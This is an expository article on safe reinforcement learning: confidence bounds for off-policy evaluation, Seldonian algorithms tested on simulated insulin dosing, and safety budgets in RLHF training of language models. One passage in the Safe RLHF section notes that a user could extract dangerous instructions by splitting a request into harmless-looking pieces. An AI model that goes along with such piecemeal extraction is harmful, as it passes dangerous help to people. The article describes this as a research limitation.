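The error of the estimate depends mostly on rare trajectories with large weights. A lower confidence bound allows for this error by subtracting a margin from the average. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the best-known formulas, gives

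lower bound = average − b · √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

where n is the number of trajectories and b is the largest possible weighted reward, which is 9 in the example.

With longer trajectories, b can be enormous. Thomas and colleagues tried the formula on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak car must back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. Each trajectory had up to 20 steps, and assuming the largest ratio at every step made b more than a billion, but the largest weighted reward in 100,000 trajectories was about 316 and the average was 0.191. Hoeffding's inequality gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000 for a quantity that cannot be negative.

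Their own bound reduces every weighted reward above a threshold c to c. This can only lower the expected value, so a lower bound for the reduced rewards is also a lower bound for the policy. Thomas later named it the collapsed upper tail (CUT) inequality:

lower bound = average of min(X, c) − 7c · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2V · ln(2/δ) / n)

Here X is a weighted reward and V is the sample variance of the rewards after capping at c. The formula uses c instead of b, in a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n. Setting c too high makes this term large, while setting it too low removes too much reward. The proof requires c to be independent of the data used to compute the bound, so the algorithm chooses c with 5% of the trajectories and computes the bound with the rest. In the mountain car problem, the best c was about 100 and the bound was 0.154.

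*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) added two approximate methods. Student's t-test assumes that the average weighted reward follows a normal distribution, which becomes roughly true as n grows. The bootstrap draws 2,000 new samples from the data with replacement and uses the spread of their averages. The paper's version also corrects for bias and skewness.

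The table compares the methods on the two-visit example. The last column shows how many trajectories each method needs for its 95% lower bound to reach the old policy's 0.124, if the sample matches the true averages.

| Method | Main assumption about the weighted rewards | Trajectories needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hoeffding | independent, with a known maximum | 23,400 |
| CUT | independent and never negative | 3,300 |
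| Student's t-test | their average is normally distributed | 550 |
| Bootstrap | the sample resembles the distribution it came from | no simple formula |

The t-test needs far less data, but its assumption is doubtful here. Among 550 visitors, about 22 would see B twice, and about 7 of those would click. More than half of the estimate would come from these 7 clicks.

Thomas and colleagues used random numbers from a skewed distribution to check how often each method gives too high a bound. CUT made no errors in 100,000 trials, which is more cautious than a 5% error rate requires. The t-test was also cautious with small samples, and its error rate approached 5% as the samples grew. The bootstrap's error rate stayed close to 5% throughout, although it was somewhat above 5% in a larger test in Thomas's dissertation. Neither of these two approximate methods guarantees an error rate of at most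 δ.

### Two million simulated visitors

Thomas and colleagues ran the advertising experiment in a simulator trained on data from a Fortune 50 company's website. The simulator represented each visitor with 31 numbers, and on each of 20 visits the policy chose between two groups of advertisements. The old policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one 0.086, about 12% more. Most trajectories contained no clicks, which made the difference hard to detect.

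With 2 million trajectories from the old policy, CUT gave a 95% lower bound of 0.077 on the new policy's reward, just above the old policy's. Such a small guaranteed improvement might not justify the cost of switching, so the researchers collected another 3 million trajectories, which raised the bound to 0.0803. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22, even with about 20 million trajectories. The real site had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so collecting 2 million trajectories is plausible, though a visitor might take months to make 20 visits.

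Thomas's dissertation repeats the exercise with data from another company, trajectories of 10 visits and a better form of importance sampling. This form weights each click only by the choices made up to that point, because later choices cannot affect the click and their probability ratios add noise. With 100,000 trajectories, 90% of them from the old policy, the lower bound on the new policy's click rate was 0.447%, above the old policy's rate of 0.432% and below the new policy's true rate of 0.496%.

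In both experiments, the simulated visitors followed fixed rules, so the results support the statistical method but do not test the assumption that future visitors will behave like past ones.

### Searching for a better policy

The improvement algorithm extends the method from evaluating a proposed policy to finding one. The user chooses a baseline and δ, and the algorithm uses a fifth of the trajectories to select a single candidate. It then computes the candidate's lower bound from the other four fifths and returns the candidate if the bound reaches the baseline. Otherwise it returns No Solution Found. Because only one candidate is tested on the held-back data, the error rate does not grow with the number of policies in the search.

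The algorithm uses the smaller set to predict the bound that the larger set would give for a policy. It then searches for a candidate with the highest estimated reward among the policies it expects to pass. With little data, this search tends to find policies whose estimates are high only by chance, so one version considers only mixtures of the old policy and a new one. If the old policy takes an action with probability 0.4, an equal mixture takes it with probability between 0.2 and 0.7, whatever the new policy is. The algorithm chooses the proportions by testing them on different parts of the smaller set.

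Thomas and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small grid world, the mountain car and a marketing simulator, with δ = 0.05 and the old policy's estimated reward as the baseline. In the mountain car problem, the results with CUT depended heavily on the amount of data:

| Trajectories | Result with CUT |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | the policy never changed in 100 trials |
| 900 | the algorithm found improvements (400 were enough with mixtures) |
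| 5,000 | the algorithm reached an optimal policy |

According to Thomas's dissertation, the algorithm returned a new policy in every trial with 5,000 trajectories. The bootstrap could produce improvements from as few as 50.

Daedalus2 repeats the search and collects new data with the best policy accepted so far. In tests, it never accepted a policy worse than the baseline in the grid world or the marketing problem, and its error rate in the mountain car problem was below 0.6%. These rates are well under the permitted 5%, but the marketing result comes from only 10 trials. An algorithm that failed in 5% of trials would still have about a 60% chance of no failures in 10.

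Daedalus2 reuses held-back data from earlier rounds, which may already have influenced the choice of later candidates. Its strict guarantee therefore holds only with CUT, and only until the policy first changes. A more conservative version, Daedalus, discards the held-back data after each change, but its 5% limit still applies to each round separately. Over k rounds, the probability of accepting at least one bad policy is at most kδ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper, which gave this bound as 2δ.

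### How to read the guarantee

The guarantee limits how often the whole procedure returns a bad policy. As Thomas explains, it does not mean that a returned policy is good with 95% confidence. Suppose the user sets a baseline that no policy can reach, and an algorithm returns No Solution Found 95% of the time and some policy the other 5%. The algorithm satisfies the guarantee, even though every policy it returns is bad.

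The approximate method that Thomas recommends can also overestimate a new policy's reward. It combines the bootstrap with a form of *weighted importance sampling*, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories. This greatly reduces the noise but biases the estimate towards the old policy's reward. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate is the reward the old policy earned. In some grid-world tests where the new policy was worse than the old one, the 95% bounds were too high far more than 5% of the time when data were scarce. Thomas considers this tolerable because the bounds were still reasonable for the old policy, so they rarely made the new policy look better. This reasoning fails if the user sets a baseline below the old policy's reward, because a policy that falls short of the baseline could then pass.

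Guaranteeing that a new policy won't fall below a baseline takes much less data than guaranteeing that it is nearly optimal. Thomas cites an algorithm with the second kind of guarantee that would need about 10¹⁷ time steps on a grid world similar to his, while his own methods find an improvement after about 1,000. The drawback is that his algorithms may never change the policy.

The data requirements can still be too high. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) concludes that the exact bounds need too many trajectories for fields such as robotics, where each trajectory takes time on a real machine. They need even more when trajectories are long or the new policy is very different from the old one. Thomas and Brunskill's *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* presents an estimator whose mean squared error is often orders of magnitude lower than that of earlier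 estimators. A more accurate estimate helps choose a candidate policy, but a guarantee still requires a valid bound on the error.

### The only harm was a fall in reward

These algorithms protect the company only against losing clicks. Suppose one in 20 visitors who see advertisement B twice files a complaint, and nobody else does. The new policy would raise the complaint rate from 0.2% to 1.8%, but it would still pass the test because it raises clicks from 0.124 to 0.196 per visitor. In 2019, Thomas and colleagues pointed out that this restriction rules out problems in which the harm is something other than a drop in the main objective.

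The same importance sampling weights work for any number recorded with each trajectory. Applied to the complaints, they would give an unbiased estimate of the 1.8%. The company could then avoid the problem of finding the right penalty to subtract from the reward, which arose with the delivery robot. The 2019 algorithms use the weights in this way so that the user can define a harm separately from the reward.

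## Seldonian algorithms and the insulin dosing experiment

People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin, and many inject some before each meal. If the dose is too small, their blood sugar stays high, which harms their health in the long run. Too large a dose can cause hypoglycaemia, dangerously low blood sugar that can lead to confusion, coma and death. In 2019, Thomas and colleagues used insulin dosing to test a Seldonian reinforcement learning algorithm. The objective was to keep blood sugar close to a target, and the constraint was that a new dosing policy must not cause more low blood sugar than the old one.

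### A constraint on the algorithm

A standard learning algorithm searches a set of allowed solutions for the one with the highest score. A doctor who wants to prevent hypoglycaemia could add a penalty to the score, but would then have to find the right size for the penalty, as the owner of the delivery robot did. The doctor could instead remove the dangerous policies from the set, but would then need to know already which doses are dangerous for this patient, and the algorithm is supposed to learn that.

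Thomas and colleagues set a problem for the designer of the algorithm instead:

choose the algorithm a that maximises f(a), subject to Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here f measures how useful the algorithm is, g again measures harm in excess of the limit, and only the data D are random. The designer has to prove that the algorithm as a whole satisfies the constraint before any user has collected data, because inspecting a single policy cannot establish this. Finding the most useful algorithm is generally intractable, so Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm Seldonian if it satisfies the constraint and is designed to do well on f, even if it is not optimal.

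The user chooses g and δ. In the simplest case, the doctor looks through past days and gives a cost of 1 to each day with hypoglycaemia and 0 to the others. The doctor must be able to recognise the harm but doesn't need to know which doses cause it.

A user can set several constraints, each with its own δ. The guarantees apply separately, so with four constraints at δ = 0.05, the probability that the returned policy violates at least one constraint can be as high as 20%. A user who wants all four to hold together has to combine them into one constraint or use a smaller δ for each.

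The definition counts No Solution Found (NSF) as safe, so an algorithm that always returns NSF is Seldonian, though useless. Thomas and colleagues warn that the framework may not suit problems where no existing policy can stay in use and someone must still make a new decision.

### One candidate, tested once

The usual Seldonian algorithm splits its data into two parts, D₁ and D₂, in the same way as the policy improvement algorithm in the marketing experiments. It selects one candidate using only D₁. The *safety test* then uses only D₂ to compute an upper confidence bound U on g for that candidate. The algorithm returns the candidate if U ≤ 0 and NSF otherwise.

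During the search, the algorithm gives every solution it predicts will fail the safety test a worse score than any solution it predicts will pass. Among the predicted failures, the score worsens as the predicted excess over the safety limit grows, which guides the search towards safer solutions.

Predictions of the safety test's result have to be cautious, because a candidate usually looks better on the data used to select it than on new data. The version based on Student's t-test therefore doubles the margin in its prediction. UMass' *Advanced Topics*, a tutorial from the University of Massachusetts group behind the framework, calls this doubling a hack and lists as open problems both finding a more principled method and choosing the best way to split the data.

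The proof that the safety test is sufficient is short. For any policy π chosen without using D₂, the bound is valid with probability at least 1 − δ:

Pr(g(π) ≤ U(π, D₂)) ≥ 1 − δ

Once D₁ is fixed, the candidate is fixed too, and D₂ is independent of it. If the candidate meets the limit, returning it is not an error. If it breaks the limit, then g(π) > 0, and the algorithm returns it only if U ≤ 0. In that case U < g(π), so the bound has failed, which happens with probability at most δ. The probability of an error is therefore at most δ for every possible D₁, and so at most δ overall.

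The proof requires a valid bound and a search that doesn't use D₂, but it assumes nothing else about how the search works. The candidate could be a neural network that nobody understands, or the result of a badly designed search, and the probability of an error would still be at most δ. A poor search only makes NSF more likely.

### A safety test in numbers

Suppose the cost is 1 for a day with hypoglycaemia and 0 otherwise, and the limit on the average is 0.05. A candidate has an average cost of 0.03 on the safety data, and δ = 0.05. The algorithm can compute the upper bound from Hoeffding's inequality or from Student's t-test:

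Hoeffding: average + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

t-test: average + t · s / √n

Here n is the number of samples, s is their standard deviation, and t is about 1.65 for large samples.

| Method | Samples | Upper bound | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoeffding | 1,000 | 0.069 | NSF |
| t-test | 1,000 | 0.039 | pass |
| Hoeffding | 10,000 | 0.042 | pass |

A candidate with the same average needs about 3,750 samples to pass with Hoeffding's inequality and about 200 with the t-test. Hoeffding's inequality requires more because it holds for any distribution between 0 and 1, including one that is half zeros and half ones, which has a standard deviation of 0.5. The t-test uses the sample's standard deviation, which is only 0.17, but it assumes the average follows a normal distribution.

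That assumption is never exactly true for zeros and ones. A candidate whose true cost was just above 0.05 would pass the t-test with 1,000 samples about 6% of the time, slightly more than δ allows. With Hoeffding's inequality, it would pass less than once in a billion times.

The t-test does much worse on small samples. Suppose the true cost is 0.06 and the test uses 30 samples. The probability that none of them contains any harm is 0.94³⁰, or about 16%. The average and standard deviation are then both zero, so the upper bound is also zero and the unsafe candidate passes. This error rate is about three times the permitted 5%.

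Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm *quasi-Seldonian* if it relies on reasonable but false assumptions of this kind. They argue that such algorithms are justified because exact bounds can require an impractical amount of data and researchers use t-tests even in high-risk medical studies. They ask designers to state the assumptions clearly. They also object to calling an algorithm Seldonian "on condition" that the averages are normally distributed, because in real problems the averages are only approximately normal.

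Reinforcement learning needs still more data, because the costs were observed under the old policy and the algorithm has to reweight them to estimate the new policy's costs. If the weights go up to 4, costs between 0 and 1 become weighted costs between 0 and 4, and Hoeffding's inequality requires 16 times as many samples for the same margin. This is why the insulin experiment used a quasi-Seldonian algorithm.

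### The dosing policy

A bolus calculator tells a patient how much insulin to inject before a meal. The experiment used a standard formula:

dose = (blood sugar − 108) / CF + carbohydrates / CR

The target blood sugar is 108 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The correction factor CF and the carbohydrate ratio CR vary from patient to patient. If a patient's blood sugar is 158 mg/dL and the meal contains 60 grams of carbohydrates, the dose is 4 + 6 = 10 units with CR = 10 and CF = 12.5. With CR = 8.5 and CF = 10, it is about 12 units. For the simulated patient in the main experiment, the first pair of settings is close to optimal and the second causes frequent hypoglycaemia.

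A doctor cannot know the best settings in advance, so in the experiment the doctor specified a range of 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF. The initial policy drew a new pair from these ranges at random each day. The algorithm could choose among 27 narrower policies. The initial policy's ranges form a rectangle when CR is plotted against CF, and the ranges of each narrower policy form a smaller rectangle inside it with a quarter of its area.

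Each trajectory was one day, with a blood sugar reading every minute and three meals of random size at random times. The only action was the choice of settings for the day, so importance sampling needed a single probability ratio per day instead of a product over many steps. In its basic form, the estimate for a small rectangle was the average over the days whose settings fell inside it. With 180 days of data, each rectangle had about 45 days.

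The cost of a day was its prevalence of low blood sugar:

cost = average over all minutes of (108 − blood sugar)² / 1623, counting readings above 108 as zero

A minute at 68 mg/dL therefore contributes about 0.99 before averaging, and a minute at 98 contributes 0.06. The usual threshold for hypoglycaemia is 70, so the cost also includes readings that are slightly below the target but not hypoglycaemic. A policy could in principle spend a little more time below 70 and still pass, if it offset this with fewer mild dips.

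The reward penalised blood sugar readings on either side of the target, weighting those below it twice as heavily as those above. Low blood sugar therefore counted in both the objective and the constraint.

The limit was the expected cost of the initial policy, which the algorithm also had to estimate. It computed an upper confidence bound on the initial policy's reward for avoiding low blood sugar (the cost with its sign reversed) and a lower bound for each of the 27 alternatives. An alternative passed only if its lower bound was at least as high as the initial policy's upper bound. The algorithm returned the passing alternative with the highest estimated reward.

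The algorithm did not need to split the data, because the 27 alternatives did not depend on it. Instead, it allowed each of the 28 bounds an error probability of 0.05/28, or about 0.18%, so the probability that at least one fails is at most 0.05 under the normal approximation. This works for a short list of alternatives, but the designer would normally split the data for a neural network with thousands of adjustable parameters.

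Thomas and colleagues also reduced the noise by comparing each day with a model's prediction. The model was a different simulated patient with similar responses. The best settings for that patient would have caused frequent hypoglycaemia in the experiment's actual subject, so the model was not useful for choosing a policy.

### Two hundred trials

The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in early tests of diabetes treatments. Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials for each amount of data, all with the same simulated adult. They compared their algorithm with a baseline that used the same estimates but had no constraint, so it always returned the alternative with the highest estimated reward.

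With little data, the baseline often returned a policy that increased low blood sugar, even though its reward penalised this. Some of its policies also earned less reward than the initial one. The baseline had picked policies that looked good by chance.

The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never returned a policy that increased low blood sugar. It began returning new policies with about one month of data, and with about five months it did so in every trial. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017) reported an earlier version of the experiment, which needed three to six months of data. No failures in 200 trials is good evidence that the error rate was below the permitted 5% for this patient, since even an algorithm with an error rate of 1.5% would have only about a 5% chance of this result.

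The constraint caused little delay. The baseline needed about 75 days of data before at least 95% of its policies were safe, and the quasi-Seldonian algorithm began to return policies frequently at around the same time. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm's main advantage was therefore in the first weeks, when it kept the old policy while the baseline made dangerous changes. A doctor using the baseline would also have no way of knowing when its changes had become reliably safe.

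Thomas and colleagues then varied the experiment, with 32 trials for each variant:

- *A constraint on time spent below 70 mg/dL.* The algorithm needed more data, probably because most minutes of the day now carried no information about the cost.
- *A constraint on time spent above 180 mg/dL.* The algorithm returned NSF in every trial. Every one of the 27 alternatives either increased high blood sugar or earned less reward than the initial policy, so this was the right answer.
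- *A worse initial range.* When the doctor's range caused both high and low blood sugar, the algorithm found policies that reduced both.
- *All ten adults in the simulator.* The error rate stayed well below 5% for every patient and every definition of harm.

These results support the method, but Thomas and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of principle and warn against using the algorithm on patients as it stands. The formula ignores insulin still active from earlier injections, and the simulations left out physical activity. The algorithm also treats days as independent samples from the same distribution, which may not be true for a real patient.

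Collecting the data is also risky. The algorithm can evaluate other settings only if the patient has tried them, so the initial policy has to vary the settings from day to day. In the main experiment, the initial policy's range included settings that caused frequent hypoglycaemia. The patient would have to follow this policy for a month or more before the algorithm proposed a change, and the guarantee does not cover that period.

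The group later rebuilt the experiment on an open-source simulator. In the Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment*, the developers first let the algorithm choose rectangles of any size. It shrank them until they contained only a few days of data, because a few lucky days can make any settings look excellent. A safety test on separate data can stop such a candidate from causing harm but can't make it useful. Penalising small rectangles did not fully solve the problem, so the developers fixed the area at a third of the original.

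Thomas and colleagues also applied the framework to fairness, using data from 43,303 Brazilian students. Standard algorithms predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, a gap of about 0.3 grade points according to UMass' *AI Safety*. The quasi-Seldonian versions kept the gap within 0.05.

### How far to trust a policy that passes

An algorithm that returns NSF 95% of the time can satisfy δ = 0.05 even if every policy it does return is unsafe, as the marketing case showed. Less extreme cases can be misleading too. Suppose 1,000 clinics each run an algorithm once on their own data. Unsafe candidates pass the test 5% of the time and safe ones 50% of the time.

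| | Poor candidate selection | Good candidate selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe candidates | 900 | 100 |
| Unsafe candidates that pass | 45 | 5 |
| Safe candidates that pass | 50 | 450 |
| Share of returned policies that are unsafe | 47% | 1% |

Both algorithms satisfy the guarantee, because neither returns an unsafe policy in more than 5% of runs. But a clinic that receives a policy from the first algorithm has a nearly 50% chance of harming its patients.

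The guarantee still implies a limit on this share:

Pr(unsafe, given that the algorithm returns a policy) ≤ δ / Pr(the algorithm returns a policy)

If the algorithm returns a policy in half of all runs, at most 10% of the returned policies are unsafe, but if it returns one in only 5% of runs, the formula gives no protection. In the insulin experiment with five months of data, the algorithm always returned a policy, so the probability of returning an unsafe policy was the same as the probability that a returned policy was unsafe. In most applications the user has only one data set and doesn't know how often the algorithm would return a policy. The user therefore has reason to be suspicious when a policy from a poor search unexpectedly passes the safety test.

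One remedy is a smaller δ. With Hoeffding's inequality, the data required grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 takes about 2.3 times as much data. A smaller δ is less reassuring for a quasi-Seldonian algorithm, because the normal approximation is usually least accurate for very rare events.

### Running the algorithm again

A clinic would probably want to update its policy as new data come in. The risk adds up over repeated runs, as it did for Daedalus. With monthly updates and δ = 0.05, the probability of at least one unsafe policy within a year can reach 60%. To keep that probability to 5%, the clinic could divide δ by 12. In the example with an observed average of 0.03, this raises the number of samples Hoeffding's inequality requires for each update from about 3,750 to about 6,850.

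Dividing δ is not enough if the clinic tests a new candidate on safety data that helped select it. Daedalus2 had the same weakness. UMass therefore advises using entirely new safety data after every NSF. For a single patient, collecting that data could take several more months before each new attempt.

Each trial in the insulin experiment ran the algorithm once on a fixed number of days, so the result of one to five months does not apply to a doctor who runs it every month until a new policy passes. Because the 27 alternatives were fixed in advance, that doctor could reuse the accumulated data as long as the δ values of all the runs added up to at most 0.05. Each run would then have a smaller δ, so the first new policy would probably come later.

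Thomas and colleagues suggest *confidence sequences* as a better solution. These bounds stay valid at every sample size at once, so a user can check them as often as desired while data accumulate. They are wider than a bound for a single check, and how to reuse data across different candidates remains an open question.

### Harms that nobody specified

In the main insulin experiment, the new policies reduced the time the patient spent with low blood sugar but increased the time with high blood sugar. The algorithm did what the user asked, because the constraint covered only low blood sugar. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not address undesirable behaviour the user never considered.

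Adding constraints helps only with harms that someone has thought of and can measure. Each added constraint is another test the candidate has to pass, so NSF becomes more likely. Some constraints, such as several common definitions of fairness, can't be satisfied together. The algorithm then returns NSF no matter how much data the user collects, and existing versions don't report why. A user who receives NSF therefore can't tell whether to wait for more data or change the constraints.

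In the insulin experiment, the limit was the amount of hypoglycaemia the initial policy caused, so a new policy could pass and still cause hypoglycaemia frequently if the initial one did. A doctor could instead set an absolute limit, such as an hour of hypoglycaemia a week. But if the existing policy already exceeded that limit, returning NSF would leave the patient on that harmful policy.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) raises a different limitation, based on the distinction between certifying a policy and regulating it. It points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate a policy that somebody else has trained. A hospital could put a supplier's dosing policy through a safety test, since the proof does not depend on where the candidate came from. But if the policy failed, the test would provide no way to make it safer.

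### The toolkit and later work

The first Seldonian algorithms were custom programs. The group released an early version of a general software package in September 2022, according to the Seldonian Toolkit's *Changelog*. *Seldonian Toolkit* (Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, 2023) describes the package's three parts: an engine that runs the algorithm, a library for comparing it with other methods, and a graphical interface for writing constraints.

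Users can type a constraint as a formula. For example, a hospital might require a diagnostic system to miss about the same share of illnesses in men and women:

|miss rate for men − miss rate for women| − 0.1 ≤ 0

The engine computes a confidence interval for each rate and combines them. Suppose the intervals are 0.10 to 0.16 for men and 0.12 to 0.17 for women. The difference is then between 0.10 − 0.17 = −0.07 and 0.16 − 0.12 = 0.04, so its absolute value is at most 0.07. Subtracting 0.1 gives an upper bound of −0.03, and the system passes. Both intervals must contain the true rates at the same time with probability at least 1 − δ. This method also works for quantities that have no unbiased estimate, such as the ratio of two rates.

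Hoag and colleagues use artificial data on house prices in two postal areas to show the drawbacks of a guarantee. The constraint requires predictions to be similarly accurate in both areas. An ordinary linear regression always violated it. The toolkit's models never did, but they were less accurate overall, and the algorithm returned NSF ("No Solution Found") until it had about 1,000 data points. The researchers chose this example to make the trade-off visible, and say that in earlier work with real data the loss of accuracy was often small.

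The Seldonian Toolkit also supports reinforcement learning from past data. The user must supply recorded episodes, the constraints and a form for the policy. The toolkit's usual settings, such as the t-test in its credit risk tutorial, make the algorithms technically quasi-Seldonian, as its developers acknowledge in that tutorial.

Other work has relaxed the assumptions or checked the proofs. UMass' *AI Safety Research* lists an algorithm for cases where the population in the training data differs from the one the system will serve, and a computer-checked proof of some of the components that make Seldonian reinforcement learning safe. The proof rules out mathematical mistakes in the parts it covers, but not a badly chosen cost function or biased data. Researchers have also studied training data corrupted by an attacker and environments that change over time, according to the *Seldonian Machine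 Learning Toolkit*.

Another extension addresses harm that appears only after a delay. A lender might approve men and women at the same rate and still leave one group worse off years later, for example if many of its members cannot repay. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) presents ELF, a classification algorithm that constrains these long-term effects. The lender needs data on what happened to earlier applicants, but it doesn't need to know in advance how its predictions affect people later.

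The insulin experiment had only 27 alternatives and one decision a day. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same data split and safety test to language models.

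## Safety budgets in language model training

A language model writes text one word or word fragment at a time. To turn one into a useful assistant, developers often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second neural network learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the language model using that network's score as the reward. But a single score combines helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. If a user asks how to pick a lock, the most helpful response gives full instructions, while the most harmless one may be a refusal.

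When a CMDP is applied to language model training, the prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the language model is the policy. A *reward model* scores helpfulness, and a separate *cost model* scores harm. The developer sets a limit on the average harm, sometimes called a *safety budget*. The training algorithm then adjusts λ, the amount of helpfulness needed to offset one unit of harm, much as it did for the robots in Safety Gym.

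### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach. Crowdworkers marked a response as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and as unsafe otherwise. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

A ranking shows which of two responses is more harmful, but not whether either is acceptable. The cost model therefore learns from the safety labels as well. Its training assumes an imaginary response with a score of 0, exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, and treats every unsafe response as more harmful than this one. The probability that a response with score C is unsafe is then

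Pr(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−C))

This gives 50% for a score of 0, 95% for a score of 3 and 5% for a score of −3.

Ideally, every response would score at most 0. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average score instead. This brings back the weakness of the lamp policy. If nine responses score −3 and one scores 10, the average is −1.7, so a limit of 0 permits the response that scores 10. The average score also doesn't correspond to any particular share of harmful responses.

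The researchers trained Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, in three rounds. On their evaluation prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Elo ratings, which summarise pairwise comparisons, imply that human judges would prefer the final model to the original about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed values of λ between 0.01 and 100. The lowest and highest values improved one objective at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 did better, but in GPT-4's evaluation they still did worse than the adjustable λ.

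The constraint probably wasn't the only cause of the drop to 2.45%. Each round added new human judgements, and from the second round onwards researchers attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful responses, then trained on those prompts too. On test data pooled from all three rounds, the cost model correctly classified only 86% of responses as safe or unsafe and correctly ranked only 70% of pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* points out that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit.

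### A whole response as one decision

A language model makes hundreds of choices when it writes a response, one for each word or fragment, but the cost model scores only the finished text. The constraint therefore treats the whole response as a single step. This avoids one of the main difficulties of CPO, which is that changing the policy changes which states it visits. Here the states are the training prompts, which stay the same whatever the model answers.

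The constraint does not, however, cover harm that builds up over a conversation. A user could ask for dangerous instructions in ten harmless-looking pieces, and each answer could satisfy the constraint on its own. Dai and colleagues list the restriction to single exchanges as a limitation of their work.

*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) models a continuing conversation as a discounted CMDP with no fixed end. It presents two algorithms that learn from human preferences without fitting a reward model, and proves that both converge to the best feasible policy. Some methods of this kind improve a policy by running slightly altered copies of it and asking people to judge the results. The copies can also do harm, so *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy used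 in training, including the copies, to meet the harmlessness limits, and proves that its algorithm does this with high probability. OptPess-LP gave a similar guarantee for problems whose states and actions are few enough to list in a table.

### How GRPO can cancel λ

Algorithms such as PPO usually train an extra network, called a critic, to estimate how much reward the model can expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without one, and Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, describe it as the dominant method of this kind for language models. GRPO generates several responses to the same prompt and compares them with each other. The advantage of response i is

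Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

The division can remove λ. Suppose a prompt asks for something harmful, and a scorer estimates the probability p that a response gives real help with it. The basic reward is 1 − p, and the Lagrangian method subtracts another λp:

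r = 1 − p − λp = 1 − (1 + λ)p

The difference between a response's reward and the group's average is now 1 + λ times as large as before, but so is the standard deviation. The factor cancels:

A = −(1 + λ)(p − average p) / ((1 + λ) · standard deviation of p) = −(p − average p) / (standard deviation of p)

The table shows this for a group of four responses.

| Harm probability p | Reward with λ = 0 | Reward with λ = 4 | Advantage in both cases |
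| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −2.0 | −1.60 |

With these advantages, harmful prompts have the same influence at every value of λ, although raising λ should make them count for more than the ordinary prompts in the same batch, on which the model earns reward by being useful. Han (2026) derived this result in *Safety as a Budget* and observed it in training, where λ climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7 but the model became no safer.

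*Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2026) proposes a "Safety-GRPO" algorithm that appears to have the same problem. The algorithm uses −λ times the cost as its reward, then divides by the reward's standard deviation. With a single constraint, λ can therefore switch the penalty on or off but hardly change its strength. The paper's experiments test other algorithms, so they would not have revealed this.

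When the reward measures something other than harm, λ cancels only partly. Girgis and colleagues show that if the algorithm first combines reward and cost and then standardises the result, the effective weight on the standardised cost is

λ · σ_C / σ_S

where σ_C is the standard deviation of the cost within the group and σ_S that of the combined score. Suppose the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the costs have one of 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated. With λ = 1, the effective weights are 0.995 for reward and 0.10 for cost. With λ = 10, both are 0.71. Raising λ still shifts the balance towards safety, but the shift depends on how much the responses in each group happen to vary.

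Their remedy, Constrained GRPO, standardises the reward and each cost separately and then combines them:

A = λ_R · (standardised reward) − λ · (standardised cost)

The multipliers now keep their intended values. (In this method, λ_R and all the cost multipliers add up to 1.) Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't exactly preserve the original Lagrangian problem. For example, a harmful response has a standardised cost of 2.6 if it is the only harmful one in a group of eight, but only 1 if four of the eight are harmful.

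### Experiments with Constrained GRPO

Girgis and colleagues compared the two orders of calculation on three tasks. In each, the cost was 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so the cost limit was the maximum allowed rate of violations.

On a 10 × 10 grid, an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or running its battery low, with each violation rate limited to 1%. Combining the terms before standardising them made the agent too cautious. Both violation rates dropped almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. With separate standardisation, the rates rose towards the limit, and learning was more consistent across five random seeds.

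The driving task used a model with 3 billion parameters that reads camera images and plans a path. The limits required it to obey each of three rules in 99% of scenes. These are the results for real scenes the model had not seen in training:

| | Before reinforcement learning | Combined first | Standardised separately | PPO-Lagrangian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No at-fault collision | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.7% | 98.6% |
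| Stays on the drivable area | 78.9% | 88.7% | 92.8% | 89.1% |
| Drives in the right direction | 97.8% | 98.7% | 98.9% | 99.4% |
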